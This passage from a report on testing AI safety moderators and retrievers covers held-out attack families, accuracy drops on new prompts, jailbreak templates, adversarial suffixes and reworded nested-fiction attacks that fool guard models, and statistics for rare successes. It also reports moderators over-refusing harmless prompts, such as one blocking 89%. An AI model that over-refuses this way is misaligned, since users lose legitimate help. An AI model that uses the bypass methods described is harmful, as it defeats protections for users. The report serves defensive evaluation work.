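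The best evidence for broader transfer comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), another defence inside the language model. Trained only on undisguised harmful requests, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, almost the same as the 96.6% it achieved after training on three families of attacks. The language model may already have detected the harm under the disguises, so the defence only had to use that detection. However, these averages could hide a family of attacks that the defence handles poorly. The defence also refused about 10% of the prompts in a test of excessive refusals, whichever families it was trained on.

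### The fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

Few operators can run a held-out-family test on a moderator they download, because they don't know what its developers trained it on. They can write new prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public moderators on 1,300 prompts from published sources and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. None of the nine moderators with separate results for the two sets scored above 51.0% on the new prompts.

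A sample of 145 is small, but the margin of error is only about eight points, so chance can't explain a fall of 57. The mix of prompts is a bigger problem. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a moderator that allows almost everything will score much better on the public set. (The source sizes that Young lists add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445, but the reported accuracies fit these proportions.)

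Llama Guard 3 8B's overall accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, almost entirely because the new set had fewer harmless prompts. The reported totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, from about 90% of those in the public set to only 29% to 36% of those in the new one.

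Young suggests that some moderators may have trained on the public prompts, a problem called contamination, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. They present harmful requests as business or research, while many of the public ones state the harm openly. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and notes that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example asks "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many policies would allow. The annotators agreed closely with each other, but Qwen3Guard's policy may still allow the question.

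Two more sets of prompts would help separate these explanations. One would reword the public prompts without making them subtler, and the other would contain new, equally blunt requests. If Qwen3Guard did badly on both, it had probably memorised the public wording. If it did badly only on the professional pretexts, the style of the attack would be the more likely cause. An operator would have to fix the weakness in either case, but contamination would also make the moderator's published scores unreliable.

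A moderator whose score drops only slightly on new prompts can still perform poorly. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but its starting score was only 56.2%. In 11.1% of cases it also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful text it was supposed to block. Any test therefore needs a rule for outputs that contain no verdict.

### When attackers choose the method

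In the invented table, the moderator with no training on professional pretexts had success rates of 2%, 3%, 4% and 60%. The average is

$$\frac{2+3+4+60}{4}\approx 17\%.$$

The average success rate would be the right figure if attackers picked a family at random. Attackers who can try all four will soon settle on professional pretexts and succeed 60% of the time. Adding six more families with a 2% success rate would lower the average to about 8% without making the moderator any safer. Developers should therefore report the success rate for the worst family as well as the average.

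Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, show how much an attacker gains by choosing among attacks, even within one family. They put 100 unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates from the internet and tested 15 moderators, including two versions of a general-purpose model prompted to moderate. They counted how many requests had at least one template that worked. As a control, they put 100 harmless requests into the same templates.

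| Moderator | Unsafe requests missed, average template | Unsafe requests missed, best template for each | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 5% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 100% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29% | 100% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0% | 1% | 45% |
| MD-Judge | 0% | 0% | 89% |

Even with a 5% miss rate, an attacker who tries all 84 templates can get a harmful request through. In the control, MD-Judge blocks nearly everything in a template, harmful or not, so its seemingly perfect results don't show that it can recognize harmful requests. Some of these refusals may still be correct, because some templates may be objectionable in themselves.

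Testers must give each attack family the same number of attempts, or the comparison will mostly reflect effort. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11.9% of attempts and on 44% of requests within its full query budget. Another attack's success rate rose only from 1.7% per attempt to 2.0% within its full budget. Testers who gave the first attack one attempt and the second its full budget would greatly underestimate the difference in danger between them. For retrievers, testers should also fix the number of planted passages and search steps. If a family needs far more computing time per attempt, they should report that too.

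Testers also have to attack the final model with its real thresholds, since attacks saved from an earlier version may no longer exploit its weaknesses. Granite Guardian's developers had included GCG suffixes in its training data, but Bassani and Sanchez found new four-token suffixes that fooled its four versions on 93% to 100% of unsafe requests. They also reworded DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. Granite Guardian 3 2B had caught every request in the original version but missed up to 98% with the new wording, apparently because it had learned the original template.

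The worst result in a table can also look bad by chance. Suppose ten attack families each have a true success rate of 5%, and testers make 30 attempts with each. There is a 47% chance that at least one family will succeed four or more times, a measured rate of at least 13%. The testers should test the worst family again with new attacks before concluding that the system is especially vulnerable to it.

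### Attacks discovered after training

Developers still know about the attack families they leave out of training, and that knowledge can influence the model's design. Attacks discovered after the training data is final more closely resemble future attacks. Developers should save the model and its thresholds, then test that version on each new attack before using the attack in training.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a moderator that its developers keep updating in production. They test it on six new threats, and they remove the examples used to start each update before drawing the test set. They also rerun six general benchmarks to check whether the updates damage performance elsewhere. Because the updated moderator's score on a threat shows how well it learned from the starting examples, only the previous version's score measures transfer to a new threat.

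An attack that is new to one model may be familiar to another. Meta built a test for its own detector, PromptGuard, from datasets that differ from the detector's training data. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives no results for competing detectors on this test, because Meta chose the data to be unfamiliar to PromptGuard. A competitor might have trained on it. Anyone who ranks several moderators on "unseen" attacks has to check that the attacks are new to all of them.

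Operators can also watch for unfamiliar attacks after release. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that compares a stream of attack prompts with each known source of attacks. It raises an alarm only after three consecutive steps in which no single known source plausibly explains the last ten prompts. The monitor detected 46% of unseen sources, while a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing defence raised the share of originally successful attacks sent to stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points.

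These tests assume that the stream contains only attacks, which isn't true of ordinary traffic. Qian and colleagues also define a source as an attack method used on a particular model, so an unseen source may be a familiar method aimed at a different model. Even so, the company could use an alarm to decide when to collect new examples and run another test.

### What a few successes prove

No successful attacks in a test doesn't mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

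$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The RAGuard experiments had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack. If no attacks succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 8.7% with 33 trials and about 1.6% with 190. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

The trials also have to be independent. If 190 test prompts are variations on ten templates, and all variations on a template succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 190. With a sample of ten, the upper bound is 26%. Testers should therefore report the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of prompts.

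The same formula shows that testing on a few held-out families proves little. Suppose a moderator fully resists all four families left out of its training. Even if those four were a random sample of all possible families, up to 53% of families could still defeat it. They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for the families that work.

Comparisons between rare events need similar care. The red-team counts for Anthropic's classifiers, given earlier, were one high-risk finding in 198,000 queries for the production version and 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. The production version received about 22% of the combined queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 findings would have a 22% chance of falling on it, and the chance of its having one or none would be

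$$0.778^{14}+14(0.222)(0.778^{13})\approx 0.15.$$

This is the one-sided p-value, and it is too high to rule out chance. The calculation also treats every query as independent, although one tester may send thousands of versions of the same idea, so the evidence is even weaker than the p-value implies.

### Errors that coincide

A system with several defences can be much safer than any one of them, but only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose the company's retriever and reranker let 20% of poisoned tickets into the top five, and its moderator misses 10% of poisoned tickets. If the errors are independent, both defences fail on

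$$0.20\times0.10=2\%$$

of tickets. But if every ticket that the moderator misses is also one that reaches the top five, both fail on 10%. Knowing the two miss rates separately only shows that the joint rate is somewhere between 0% and 10%.

The retriever and the moderator are likely to miss the same attacks when they share a weakness. A fluent ticket with no odd tokens and no obvious instruction, for example, is hard for the retriever to rank down and hard for the moderator to flag. If both models trained on the same generator's attacks, they may also both miss attacks that generator doesn't produce. A joint test therefore has to leave the same attack family out of both training sets. If only the moderator has trained on that family, it may catch attacks the retriever misses, and the test may not reveal a weakness that a new family would expose.

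To measure the joint rate, testers should send each attack through the complete system and record what every component does with it. If 200 of 1,000 poisoned tickets reach the top five and the moderator misses 60 of those, the joint rate is 6%, three times the independent estimate. The test should continue to the final answer, because the language model may ignore a poisoned ticket or repeat its claim. Testers should also let attackers optimise against the whole pipeline. Nie and colleagues' attack on both the retriever and the reranker, described earlier, shows how much protection can be lost this way.

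Adding a second moderator can increase false refusals even as it reduces successful attacks. If one moderator blocks 1% of harmless questions and another blocks 2% of harmless answers, between 2% and 3% of harmless requests fail, depending on how often the two make mistakes on the same requests. The second moderator can therefore make the assistant worse for most of its users.

### Results to ask for

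An operator choosing a hardened retriever or moderator should ask its developers for these results:

- A list of the attack families in training and those left out, with an explanation of how each works and the date when the training data became final.
- The complete table of training families against test families, including a model with no adversarial training and repeated training runs.
- The success rate of the worst family left out, along with the number of attempts, search steps and planted passages, and what the attacker could see.
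- Results for attacks that people optimised against the final model and its actual thresholds.
- Results for attacks discovered after the training data became final, recorded before any retraining.
- The number of successes and trials behind every percentage, with confidence bounds and the number of distinct attacks.
- Effectiveness without an attack, reported separately for each dataset, including a sample of the operator's own queries.
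- False refusals on ordinary traffic, on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and on harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks. *Confidently Wrong* includes 339 harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, found one that blocked more than 20% of the harmless prompts in a similar test.
- For the complete pipeline, the share of attacks that defeat every defence, the share that lead to a wrong answer, and the share of harmless questions that get no useful answer.
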